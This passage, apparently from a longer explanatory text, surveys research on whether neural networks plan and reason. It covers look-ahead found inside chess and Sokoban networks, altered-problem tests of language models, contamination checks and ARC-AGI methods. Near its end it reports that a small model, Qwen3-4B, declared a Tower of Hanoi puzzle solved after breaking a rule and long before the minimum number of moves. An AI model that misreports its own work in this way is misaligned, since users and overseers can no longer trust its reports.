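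MuZero's Atari results took 20 billion frames of play. A version designed to use less data reached a median of 731% with 200 million frames per game, which is about 39 days of non-stop play at Atari's 60 frames per second. MuZero needs so much practice because its dynamics function starts with random weights and has to learn everything it predicts about a game from recorded play of that game.

If a rule changed after training, MuZero's simulations would still follow the old one, like those of the searching program in the key-and-door game. MuZero would need further training, because its version of the rule is spread across its weights and a programmer couldn't fix it by correcting one line.

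### Grandmaster-level chess without search

If priors can absorb the benefits of search, a network might play well without searching. Ruoss and colleagues tested this idea in chess. They took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and used Stockfish 16 to evaluate each legal move in every position for 50 milliseconds, which produced 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning. They then trained a transformer with 270 million weights to predict the estimate from the position and the move. The program plays the legal move with the highest prediction, without simulating any replies.

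The program reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess. Against other programs on the site it reached only 2299, while Stockfish at 50 milliseconds per move reached 2713. Ruoss and colleagues offer several explanations for the gap. People resign hopeless positions that programs play out, people and programs rarely play each other, so their ratings may not be comparable, and programs may punish occasional tactical mistakes more severely than people do.

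The network's rating against humans also reflects a little help from Stockfish. In overwhelmingly winning positions, the network sometimes switched between winning plans without completing any of them. When it gave all of its top five moves a winning chance above 99%, the researchers had Stockfish confirm this and choose among them. As the method is described, they used no Stockfish moves in the puzzle test, where the network solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, nearly the same share as AlphaZero with search.

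Memorised positions can't account for this, because only 1.33% of the puzzle positions appeared in the training data. For positions from ordinary games, the figure was 14.7%, mostly from openings. Ruoss and colleagues conclude that the network learned an approximate version of Stockfish's search-based evaluation.

That conclusion concerns what the network's outputs approximate and leaves open how the network computes them. It might trace moves and replies through its layers, or recognise thousands of patterns that tend to go with winning. In smaller models with equal numbers of weights, puzzle accuracy rose from 54.7% with two layers to 81.3% with sixteen, then fell slightly with thirty-two. Both step-by-step calculation and elaborate pattern recognition need layers, so choosing between these explanations requires looking inside a network.

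### Probes and patches

As a network processes a position, each layer produces numbers called activations. To probe a network, researchers record its activations on many positions and train a very simple classifier to predict something from them, such as the move the network will make two turns later. If the classifier succeeds on new positions, the activations contain that information.

Even when a probe finds information in a network, the network may not use it. The probe might also compute the answer itself, so careful studies compare it with a second probe trained on the raw board or on a network with random weights. A probe that fails doesn't prove much either, since the information may be there in a form too complicated for a simple classifier to detect.

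Activation patching tests whether the network uses the information. Researchers run the network on a position and on a slightly altered version with a different best move. They then run it on the original again, but replace the activations in one part of the network with those from the altered version. If the output changes sharply, the decision depended on something in that part. *Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers* (2026) likewise states that probing can reveal that information is present, while patching can show that the network relies on it.

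Patching is also limited because it locates important information without showing what it means, and because the result depends on which pairs of positions the researchers pick. A convincing case for look-ahead needs evidence from both methods for the same future move.

### Look-ahead inside Leela

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues applied both methods to Leela's network with its external search switched off. The network is a transformer that keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can examine what it stores about a particular square.

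The researchers started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and kept 22,500 that Leela's network solved but a weaker network didn't. In one, White sacrifices a knight on the square g6, a black pawn takes it, and a white rook gives checkmate on h4. A player who looks ahead has to consider h4 before moving the knight. They altered each puzzle slightly, looking for changes that strongly affected Leela's choice but barely affected the weaker network's, and then patched one square at a time.

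The destination of the player's second move, h4 in this example, mattered far more than it would if the network considered only the current position. Patching that square in one of the middle layers reduced the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to cut a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect among the other squares in each puzzle, excluding the first move's destination and the altered square, averaged only 0.55.

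Jenner and colleagues also found one way this information reaches the decision. Transformers move information between positions through components called attention heads. In one head, a single number often controls the flow from the square of the later move to the square of the first move. The network has about 1.5 million such numbers, and setting this one to zero reduced the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A simple probe on the trained network identified the later move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on a network with random weights.

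This is strong evidence that the network looks ahead in some positions. It is unclear how often it does so, because the researchers selected puzzles that seemed to require it. Their filtering also favoured sacrifices like the knight move, where the effects were stronger. They traced only one line of play per puzzle and didn't test whether the network compares alternatives, as search would. This version of Leela had learned from the results of an earlier version's tree search, so its training directly rewarded moves that look-ahead would find.

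Later studies have used the same network. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) uses a version that Jenner and colleagues adapted to take only the current board as input, which makes altered positions easier to construct and doesn't weaken its play. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the patching on "forgotten" puzzles, whose solutions appear partway through the network but not in its final output. It examines whether look-ahead fails in these cases, and argues that learned preferences about moves can override look-ahead that works normally. If so, finding look-ahead inside a network doesn't guarantee that the network's move will follow from it.

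### Plans inside a Sokoban network

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. Two teams studied a type of network that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It repeats its internal computation three times per move and carries activations from one move to the next. The networks learned by trial and reward alone, without being given a simulator or a search program.

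In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) count a network as planning only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. They trained probes on the network to predict, for each square, which way the agent would next step onto it and which way a box would next leave it. These probes did far better than probes on the raw board. Drawn as arrows, their predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Some routes grew forward from a box and others backward from a target, and the network sometimes replaced a blocked short route with a longer one. When the researchers held the agent still for five steps at the start of a level, its plan matched its later actions more closely.

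Bush and colleagues tested whether the plan controls behaviour by building levels with a short and a long route and editing the agent's activations to favour the long one. Edits to the last layer made the agent take the long route in 98.8% of cases and push a box along the long route in 80.6%. Random edits of similar size did so in 27.8% and 4.1% of cases.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, used standard hard levels, which usually have no convenient second route. Their probe predicted box movements 50 steps in advance with at least 90% accuracy. Editing the plan for a box changed its direction as intended in 49.3% of cases. This rose to 82.5% when they tried all three alternative directions and counted any success, since many of the failed edits would have pushed a box into a dead end. Editing the agent's own route worked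 in only 7.1% of cases, far below the result on the purpose-built levels. On hard levels, the agent seems to rely mainly on its plan for the boxes.

The agent also often walked in circles at the start of a level without touching a box, even though each step lowered its score. Taufeeque and colleagues found that its plan improved faster during these circles than at comparable moments. Forcing it to wait for six steps removed about 75% of the early circles, and the extra computation raised its success rate by 4.7%. The agent had apparently learned in training to gain time to compute before making an irreversible push.

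The teams differ on whether this amounts to search. Bush and colleagues think it strongly resembles a search that works from both ends at once. Taufeeque and colleagues call a process search only if it generates several plans, values each one and picks the best. They found no sign that the network stores values for competing plans, though they have low confidence in this conclusion. The network may repeatedly improve one plan without comparing it with another complete plan.

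*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) then explained part of the mechanism. Certain groups of activations each represent one direction of pushing, and a high activation at a square means that a box there will go that way. The weights connecting these groups encode how each push changes a box's position. The network uses these weights to extend routes forward from boxes and backward from targets, while negative activations mark obstacles. Training by reward thus produced part of a world model in the weights, though nobody had designed one.

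### New positions under familiar rules

These findings refute the claim that a trained network can only apply ready-made responses. A Sokoban agent that revises its route before its first push is evaluating possible moves in a level it has never seen. By the definition used here, it is more than a precomputed policy, even though its weights are fixed.

However, only the positions are new, and the rules stay the same. DeepMind wrote them into AlphaZero's simulator, and MuZero learned them through long practice. The Sokoban network's weights encode the effect of a push. Leela's network has 78 attention heads whose patterns match the moves of knights, bishops or rooks. Blocking the relevant heads on the later move's square greatly reduced the network's confidence in the right answer in 60% of the puzzles tested. If a designer changed how knights move, the knight heads would presumably still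 match the old moves.

The tests on unusual Sokoban levels changed the layout but not the mechanics, so a push still moved a box one square. Bush and colleagues added boxes and made walls appear and disappear, and found examples in which the network still formed sensible plans. Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the network's final output stage so that it could handle bigger grids. The modified network solved 64 of 484 levels larger than its training levels in both dimensions, compared with 221 of 486 levels within the original size.

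An agent would have to revise its world model during play to cope with a box that suddenly slid until it hit a wall. A network that carries activations forward could in principle store this revision without changing its weights, but it is never rewarded for this if a push always has the same effect during training.

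## Testing whether language models recall or reason

Researchers who study a Sokoban network know which rules its training contained, but people outside the developer usually don't know this about a language model, because the training text is vast and often secret. Many researchers therefore take a problem the model can solve, change it, and measure how far accuracy falls.

### How the altered-problem test works

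A test can distinguish recall from reasoning by changing a familiar problem without changing the reasoning it requires. It can change surface details, such as the names and numbers in a story problem, or a single assumption, such as the number base. In ordinary arithmetic, 36 + 48 is 84. In base 9, which uses only the digits 0 to 8, 6 + 8 is one nine with five left over, so the 1 carries over, giving 85. Someone who understands carrying only has to carry at nine instead of ten, but a model that has memorized the sum will tend to answer 84.

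Memorisation is only one possible cause of a drop in accuracy on the altered problems. Suppose a model has memorised nothing and works out the answers to 100 questions, each of which takes four calculations. If it gets 99% of the calculations right, it answers about 96 questions correctly ($0.99^4 \approx 0.96$). The altered questions contain larger numbers, so its accuracy per calculation drops to 97% and it answers about 89 correctly. If five altered questions also have a second reasonable reading, which the model takes, its score falls to about 84. If three more need answers longer than the model is allowed to write, it falls to about 81, a total drop of 15 points without any memorisation.

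A good test therefore matches the difficulty of the two versions, checks the wording, and leaves enough room for the answer. The studies below differ mainly in how well they did this.

### Counterfactual tasks

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) changed one assumption in each of 11 tasks. Most tests vary a task's input, such as the two numbers to add, but this study varied the conditions, such as the base. Models had to add two-digit numbers in bases 8, 9, 11 and 16, work with a version of Python that counts list items from one instead of zero, judge chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped, and find chords on retuned guitars. The prompt stated the new condition each time.

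A model might fail because it didn't understand that condition, so the researchers added a simpler question to each task. For base 9, they asked which number follows a given one. A model that answers that 20 follows 18 has understood the base.

Wu and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, an early Claude and the second-largest PaLM-2. All four generally did much worse on the altered tasks, and in arithmetic some fell from near-perfect to near-zero accuracy. GPT-4 usually passed the comprehension questions, so misunderstood instructions can't explain most of its losses. But the models mostly beat chance on the altered tasks, and those that did well on the ordinary versions tended to do well on the altered ones too. The researchers concluded that reciting and reasoning lie on a continuum and that a model can do some of both.

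The researchers' best evidence for reciting is that the models did better at arithmetic in bases 8 and 16, which are more common in text about computing, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to base 10. Sixteen worked examples in the prompt narrowed the gap with base 10, though it remained large in bases 9, 11 and 16. As numbers grew to four digits, GPT-4's accuracy declined much more slowly in base 10 than in other bases, which the researchers took as a sign of memorised answers. But there are 81 million possible pairs of four-digit numbers, so a well-practised procedure seems at least as likely.

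Wu and colleagues admit they couldn't match difficulty perfectly. Base 11 has an extra digit, and sums in base 9 are slightly longer on average. They also had no human results and only hypothesized that people would cope with the new conditions given enough time.

### Grade-school questions with new names and numbers

GSM8K is a popular collection of more than 8,000 grade-school story problems, and its public questions could easily have entered training data. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple (2024) turned 100 of these problems into templates with blanks for names and numbers, then filled each template in 50 ways, changing only these details. They gave the resulting 5,000 questions to 25 models, with eight worked examples in every prompt.

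"GSM-Symbolic" also includes harder versions of the problems, with one or two extra conditions, and a version called GSM-NoOp, which adds a clause that should make no difference to the answer. In one GSM-NoOp problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average." The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

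The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of the models.

| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74.0 | 74.6 | 28.3 | 18.6 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

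Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models weren't capable of genuine logical reasoning and instead imitated reasoning steps from their training data. Changing only the names and numbers gives weak support for this, since GPT-4o's score fell by almost nothing. Adding conditions is also weak evidence, because it makes a question harder for anyone. Adding an irrelevant clause gives the strongest support, because it greatly lowered every model's score, and showing the models eight worked examples of the same question without the clause generally didn't restore their scores.

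In *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts), Ivanova and colleagues argued that several of the smaller drops in accuracy could be due to chance. A model with a true accuracy of 87% will often score anywhere from 80% to 94% on 100 questions. Mirzadeh and colleagues conceded that their results are not statistically significant under the critics' assumptions, but they rejected those assumptions. They argued that a solver that understands a question should get every renamed version of it right, so any variation between versions indicates a problem. They acknowledge that people don't quite meet this demanding standard either.

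Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, ran 20 of the original models again. In simplified form, they fitted this equation to each model's answers:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{wrong})} = a_{\text{question}} + b \cdot \text{variant} + c \cdot \gamma$$

Here $a$ lets each template have its own difficulty, and "variant" is 1 for an altered question and 0 for an original. The term $\gamma$ is the sum of the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in the question, so it grows by one for every extra digit. A clearly negative $b$ means that altering the question makes the model do worse, even after the equation accounts for larger numbers.

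Without $\gamma$ in the equation, only 8 of the 20 models showed a significant change. The altered questions contained larger numbers than the originals, and including $\gamma$ removed the significance in half of the remaining cases. Five of the eight models also showed no significant change under any of four other prompt formats, in two of which the models wrote a short program instead of doing the arithmetic.

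Mirzadeh and colleagues had checked the arithmetic themselves. Gemma2-9b-it's equations were right 98.9% of the time on GSM8K and 98.3% on the altered questions. If a typical question takes four equations, that difference accounts for about two of the eight percentage points this model lost. Larger numbers therefore explain part of the effect, though how much depends on the model. Długosz and colleagues didn't re-examine the effect of adding irrelevant clauses, which lowered accuracy by far more than chance could explain.

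### Repeats with newer models

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) did re-examine them, with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple never released its questions with irrelevant clauses, so the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write new ones, which yielded 945 usable questions. Accuracy fell almost exactly as it had in 2024. The researchers then had GPT-5.5 check whether the added clauses were truly irrelevant, and it approved only 117 of the questions. On those, the models' accuracy fell by zero to two points, which is statistically indistinguishable from no loss.

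The researchers conclude that the models had reasonably assumed that the extra information mattered because it was mentioned. This is plausible for the kiwis but less convincing for some of the clauses that the audit removed. In one, an item had been on sale for €12 "last month", which a careful reader would ignore when working out today's price. In 2024, o1-preview failed on a similar question. When asked what Liam should pay now, given that prices were 10% lower last year, it took 10% off. The audit may therefore have removed real mistakes along with unfair questions. The two models used as auditors often disagreed, and 117 questions are too few to rule out a loss of several points. Neither study gave its questions to people, which would have shown how a reasonable reader answers them.

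Other repeat tests suggest that weaker models lose more accuracy. *MathRobust-LV* (2025) reports that every recent model it tested still did worse on GSM-Symbolic than on GSM8K. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) applied seven types of changes, in increasing amounts, to the same 100 problems. Distracting material caused a collapse only in GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. By 2026, Apple's altered questions had been public for well over a year, so newer models may also have trained on them.

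These drops in performance persist outside grade-school arithmetic. *MemoReason* (2026) pairs factual documents with fictitious ones built from the same templates, so the text's structure and the question's logic stay the same. Models still do worse on the fictitious versions, where they can't draw on stored facts. Earlier tests often compared fictitious documents with an unrelated factual set, so one set may simply have been harder.

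*The Illusion of What If* (2026) asked six leading models to work out the consequences of imagined changes to the world. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 did best, though all six were far from perfect. The answers were long and open-ended, and the paper reports no scores on a matched set of ordinary questions for comparison. The results therefore show that the task is hard, but not that unfamiliar premises caused the models' failures.

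### "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, an overlapping team at Apple moved from story problems to puzzles whose size they could control. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four of them:

- In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of $n$ disks takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves.
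- In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers in a row must swap sides by sliding or jumping forward. With $n$ checkers of each colour, this takes at least $(n+1)^2 - 1$ moves.
- In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there.
- In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks by moving only the top ones.

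The team compared reasoning models with versions of the same models that answer without long written reasoning, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its "thinking" on and off. Each model had 25 attempts per puzzle size and had to list every move, which a simulator checked. The ordinary versions did as well or better on small puzzles, while the reasoning versions did better on medium-sized ones. Both solved almost none of the large ones.

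Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, nearly every time. Reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. Near that point, they also wrote less reasoning than on easier puzzles, although they were well below their output limit. When Shojaee and colleagues put the solution method in the prompt, so that the models only had to carry it out, accuracy collapsed at about the same size. River Crossing with three pairs takes only 11 moves, but Claude typically made its first mistake after about four. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that large River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so few appeared in the models' training data.

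Lawsen (2025) replied with *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which he credits mostly to the AI model Claude Opus. The paper raised three main objections.

The first was about output length. A model writes in tokens, which are short pieces of text, and a Hanoi move takes about ten. Fifteen disks need 32,767 moves, or more than 300,000 tokens, but the models could write at most 64,000 to 100,000. Another user had repeated the experiment, and a model described the pattern, then wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

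The second was that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs with a three-person boat, which Apple used in its larger puzzles. The simulator had marked the model as failing each time it didn't solve one of these impossible puzzles.

Lawsen asked several models to write a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. They did very well and used fewer than 5,000 tokens, but he ran too few trials to draw a firm conclusion.

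The objection about impossible puzzles is correct, and Shojaee and colleagues dropped those cases in a revised version, along with towers of more than 12 disks. Output length doesn't explain the rest of the collapse. Eight disks take 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens, and the first illegal move usually came at around move 40. Lawsen calculates that the models would reach their output limit at 12 or 13 disks, and he grants that the collapse came well before that. He thinks the models misjudged how much they could write and stopped early. This fits their shrinking reasoning but doesn't explain the illegal moves.

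The programs show that the models have learned the method, but they are poor evidence of reasoning because the Tower of Hanoi is a stock exercise in programming courses and its solution probably appears many times in the training data. Shojaee and colleagues give this as their reason for not allowing programs. It also weakens their own test, because if the models have already learned the method, a long list of moves mainly tests whether they can carry it out without error. A solver that gets each move right 99% of the time will finish 31 moves without error in 73% of attempts, but 255 moves in only 8%. Its success rate appears to collapse suddenly even though its accuracy on each move is unchanged. *Beware General Claims about Generalizable Reasoning* likewise criticises the Apple team for overlooking mundane explanations.

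Shojaee and colleagues tested one such explanation, that models fail through unlucky choices of token, since they normally choose each token partly at random. When the team switched off the randomness in DeepSeek-R1, the model still collapsed at eight disks. This rules out unlucky choices, but the model could still lose track of where the disks are.

*A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, in Communications of the ACM, describes Apple's Tower of Hanoi results as damning and notes that Herbert Simon solved the puzzle with AI in 1957. But it also says that many people make mistakes with eight disks. Apple's team tested no human players, so the models' collapse on the puzzle doesn't show that they performed below human level.

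Later tests have supported parts of both sides. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) repeated the Hanoi and River Crossing tests. According to The Decoder, the Spanish team behind it found that models reliably solved even large River Crossing puzzles once the impossible ones were removed, but still struggled with some moderately difficult cases. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) stopped at eight Hanoi disks to avoid the dispute over output length, and puts the limit for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 at roughly seven or eight. In *BeyondBench* (2025), the small model Qwen3-4B, working without extended reasoning, broke a rule at move 23 of a seven-disk puzzle and reported the puzzle solved at move 63, although it takes at least 127 moves. All these tests used models from 2025 or earlier, so they give little indication of how the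 models of late 2026 would do.

### Detecting contamination

Concern that models had already trained on the standard tests prompted both Apple studies. The most direct check is to search the training data for the test questions. Ruoss and colleagues could do this for their chess network because they had assembled its data. Outsiders usually can't search a commercial model's data, and a search for matching words would miss translated or reworded questions. Outsiders can instead give the model the first half of a question and see whether it reproduces the rest word for word. A model that does so has almost certainly trained on that text, though it may have learned the answer even if it fails this test.

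Another method is to write new questions of the same kind and compare scores. GSM1k, for example, imitates the style and difficulty of GSM8K, and its makers kept it private so that developers couldn't train on it. A model that does much better on the old set has probably trained on the old questions or on close copies. This works only if the two sets are equally hard, which human results can help check. Shojaee and colleagues compared scores on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. People did better in 2025, which suggests that the 2025 exam was no harder, but models did worse. The researchers take this as a possible sign that the 2024 questions had entered the training data.

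Problems written after a model's training cut-off, the date its training data ends, are stronger evidence of reasoning because the model can't have stored their answers. The cut-off has to cover every stage of training, including fine-tuning, and the model mustn't be able to look up the answer online during the test. Even then, a new problem can closely resemble an old one. *BeyondBench* generates fresh puzzles automatically, which protects against copied answers, but a new Tower of Hanoi puzzle needs the same method as an old one. A previously unsolved mathematics problem gives better protection because no solution existed to copy.

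### Tracing answers to training documents

When researchers do have the training data, they can investigate where an answer came from. As described earlier, Ruis and colleagues estimated each document's influence on the answers. They found signs of copied facts in factual answers and reused methods in mathematical ones.

Other researchers have looked at how often material appears in the training data instead of how much it influences a model's answers. As Wu and colleagues recount, Razeghi's team found in 2022 that models did arithmetic significantly better when the numbers were common in the training data. Dziri and colleagues (2023), whose work Mirzadeh and colleagues cite, broke multi-step problems into graphs of small calculations. The training data was much more likely to contain the whole chain of calculations when a model's answer was right than when it was wrong.

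These findings are compatible, because a model can learn a general method from many documents and still carry it out more reliably on familiar numbers and familiar chains of steps. But frequency studies only find correlations, and common problems may be easier for other reasons, such as smaller numbers. Influence estimates come closer to showing causation, though they are approximate. None of these studies traced the source of a model's answer when the problem called for a new method.

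### Whether reusing a learned procedure is reasoning

The case for counting the reuse of learned procedures as reasoning rests on how people solve problems. A pupil gets credit for solving a story problem without having invented long division. The pupil still has to see that the problem calls for division, work out which quantity goes where, put the steps in order and notice if the answer is absurd. No stored procedure settles all of that for every story. If reusing procedures ruled out reasoning, most of what engineers, doctors and mathematicians do each day wouldn't be reasoning either. Models can also combine procedures to solve new problems. Even *GSM-Symbolic* defines reasoning as using logical steps to reach a novel goal, which doesn't require the steps themselves to be new.

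The case against human-level reasoning starts with how the models' procedures fail. Someone who understands carrying can add in base 9 as well as in base 8, though perhaps slowly. The models of 2023 couldn't, and did better in whichever base was more common in text. This suggests that their skill was tied to the conditions under which they learned it. A solver also needs to know why a procedure works to repair it when something changes, and the procedure itself doesn't include that knowledge. On this view, models appear to reason because their training covers so many conditions that testers rarely try any others.

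The second argument is stronger against the models of 2023 than against those of 2026, whose scores drop much less when school problems are altered. Reusing a procedure can be reasoning, as the first argument holds, but that doesn't show that a model can manage without a suitable procedure. Altered-problem tests can't show this either, because the problems nearly always include the new rule. A model asked to add in base 9 is told the base, whereas the player in the key-and-door game has to work out that the rule has changed when a door stays shut.

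## Inferring a rule from a few examples in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 shows the solver a few examples of a rule, which the solver has to infer and apply to a new case. Every puzzle has its own rule, so a stored answer to one doesn't solve another. François Chollet published the first set in 2019 alongside his definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, and ARC Prize released a harder second set in March 2025. The best commercial models now score above 90% on both sets, which is more than the average person who took the tests. It is still disputed how much of this comes from inferring rules on the spot and how much from practice on similar puzzles.

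### A small puzzle

Each puzzle has a few example pairs, usually two to five, each made up of an input grid and the output grid that a hidden rule produces from it. Grids are at most 30 by 30 cells, and each cell has one of ten colours. The solver then gets a new input grid and has two attempts to produce the whole output grid with every cell correct. People see the grids as coloured squares, while ARC Prize gives them to language models as arrays of digits.

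In this invented puzzle, 0 is an empty cell, 3 is green and 6 is magenta. The two examples are:

$$
\begin{bmatrix}3&0&0\\0&0&6\\0&0&0\end{bmatrix}\rightarrow\begin{bmatrix}0&0&0\\0&0&0\\3&0&6\end{bmatrix}
\qquad
\begin{bmatrix}0&6&0\\0&3&0\\0&0&0\end{bmatrix}\rightarrow\begin{bmatrix}0&0&0\\0&6&0\\0&3&0\end{bmatrix}
$$

The test input and its solution are:

$$
\begin{bmatrix}6&0&3\\0&0&6\\3&0&0\end{bmatrix}\rightarrow\begin{bmatrix}0&0&0\\6&0&3\\3&0&6\end{bmatrix}
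$$

At least two rules fit the first example. Coloured cells might fall until something stops them, or they might all jump to the bottom row. In the second example, the magenta cell comes to rest on top of the green one, which rules out the jump. A solver who notices this can fill in the test output.

The puzzle requires only the idea that objects persist, fall and block one another, not language or factual knowledge. The designers restrict all their puzzles to such "Core Knowledge", which also includes counting and basic geometry. Children typically acquire this knowledge before the age of four.

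ARC-AGI-2 has the same format but combines several rules in one puzzle. In one example from *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025), the solver has to crop the grid to a framed area, rescale the coloured shapes and fit each into the matching hole. In other puzzles, each step depends on the result of the previous one, or some feature of the grid determines how the rule applies. The falling puzzle would have such a feature if the colour of one corner cell determined whether the other cells fell or rose. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 82 approaches, puts the average number of steps at 2.7, up from 1.3 in ARC-AGI-1.

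### How people did

ARC Prize has little human data of its own for ARC-AGI-1. Two people tried the private puzzles, scored 97% and 98%, and together solved every one. They weren't typical, since the average worker on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk solved 77% of the public evaluation puzzles in a New York University study that Vahdati and colleagues cite.

The human tests for ARC-AGI-2 were much larger. Between November 2024 and May 2025, 407 people came to a conference room for 90-minute sessions and worked alone on computers. ARC Prize paid them $115 to $150 per session plus $5 for each puzzle they solved. They made 13,405 attempts at test grids and got 62% right, with a median time of 2.3 minutes per attempt. Their occupation, programming experience and mathematical background had no clear relation to their results, which supports the claim that the puzzles don't depend on specialist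 knowledge.

ARC Prize then discarded any puzzle that fewer than two people had solved. The claim that humans can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-2 is therefore true by construction, and it describes the volunteers as a group. Between two and ten people attempted each puzzle. Across the final set, they solved 66% of the test grids they tried, and Vahdati and colleagues put the average individual's accuracy at 60%. A program that scores 70% does better than the typical volunteer, even though it fails puzzles that at least two volunteers solved.

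The machine results come from different sets of puzzles too. Anyone can download the public puzzles and train on them. ARC Prize tests commercial models on a semi-private set, which it doesn't publish but which could leak because these models run on their developers' servers. The private set is for competition entries, which run without internet access on the data-science platform Kaggle. Even a private set can reveal a little through the scores teams receive. Four competitions between 2020 and 2024, only the last of them run by ARC Prize, used the same 100 private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and gave out an estimated 10,000 scores in total, from which teams could learn which changes helped.

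### Brute-force program search

The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles by brute-force program search. Before the test, the programmer wrote a library of simple grid operations. For each puzzle, the program tried combinations of these operations to find one that turned every example input into its output, then ran it on the test input. If the library contained "let every cell drop", the program would solve the falling puzzle almost at once.

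Such a program does work out during the test which operations fit a new puzzle, but its programmer supplied all the concepts. The number of candidate solutions also grows very quickly with their length. With 100 operations, there are 10,000 two-step candidates and a million three-step ones.

In the 2020 competition, 49% of the private puzzles were solved by at least one entry, mostly with variations on this method. Chollet and colleagues saw this as a flaw in ARC-AGI-1, since raw computing power might be enough to solve nearly half of the puzzles, and they designed ARC-AGI-2 to resist such methods. The 2020 winner scores 17% on the semi-private ARC-AGI-1 set but only 1.6% on the semi-private ARC-AGI-2 set.

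Guided search can do better. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe a program that uses no neural network. It favors short solutions and uses built-in pattern detectors to choose what to try. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation puzzles, using about 30 seconds of CPU time on each. Combined with the neural system that won the 2025 competition, it reached 31.53% on the Kaggle leaderboard.

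### Test-time training

Language models grew more than 10,000-fold between 2020 and early 2024, but the best ARC-AGI-1 scores only reached about 34%. Test-time training, which updates a model's weights using the test problem's own examples, then raised the best score above 50% in the 2024 competition.

Two or three examples are too few to train on directly, so the system makes variants of them. It can rotate and mirror the falling puzzle into eight orientations and recolour its two kinds of cell in 72 ways, which gives 576 versions with the same logic. In each version it can hide one output grid and adjust the network's weights until the network predicts that grid from the rest. It then predicts the answer to the real test input. These systems learn from each puzzle as they solve it, unlike KataGo, whose weights stayed fixed however often it lost in the same way.

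They also rely on extensive preparation. NVARC, a team of two NVIDIA researchers, won the 2025 competition with 24% on the private ARC-AGI-2 set. They started from a language model with 4 billion weights. Vahdati and colleagues report that the winning teams needed hundreds of thousands of artificial training examples. According to the survey, adapting to the individual puzzle adds 20 to 30 percentage points on ARC-AGI-1 over models whose weights or methods stay fixed.

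CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, has no such preparation. It has only 76,000 weights, which start at random values for every puzzle. It spends about 20 minutes looking for the shortest description that reproduces the puzzle's grids, on the assumption that a short description has to capture the rule, and then fills in the missing output. *ARC Prize 2025*, a report on that year's competition by Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), gives its score as 20% on the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation set and 4% on ARC-AGI-2. These scores are low, but they are unusually clean evidence of rule-finding, because the network's design is its only advance preparation and it has no other puzzles to remember.

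Small networks do much better when they can also learn from other ARC puzzles. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained one from scratch on the public training puzzles and the evaluation puzzles, keeping the test answers hidden. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a network with 75 million weights that trained only on ARC data. Training and answering together took a little over four hours. The network scored about 76% on ARC-AGI-1 but about 17% on ARC-AGI-2. Both Vakde's and Cognizant's results are from the public evaluation set, which has generally proved easier than the private one. Cognizant's result still shows that a system can do well on ARC-AGI-1 without any broad ability to reason.

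### Long written reasoning

OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 brought the next advance. They are trained only before the test, and during it they work on a puzzle only by writing. On the falling puzzle, a model might write that all coloured cells go to the bottom row, check this rule against the second example, find that it doesn't fit, and try another.

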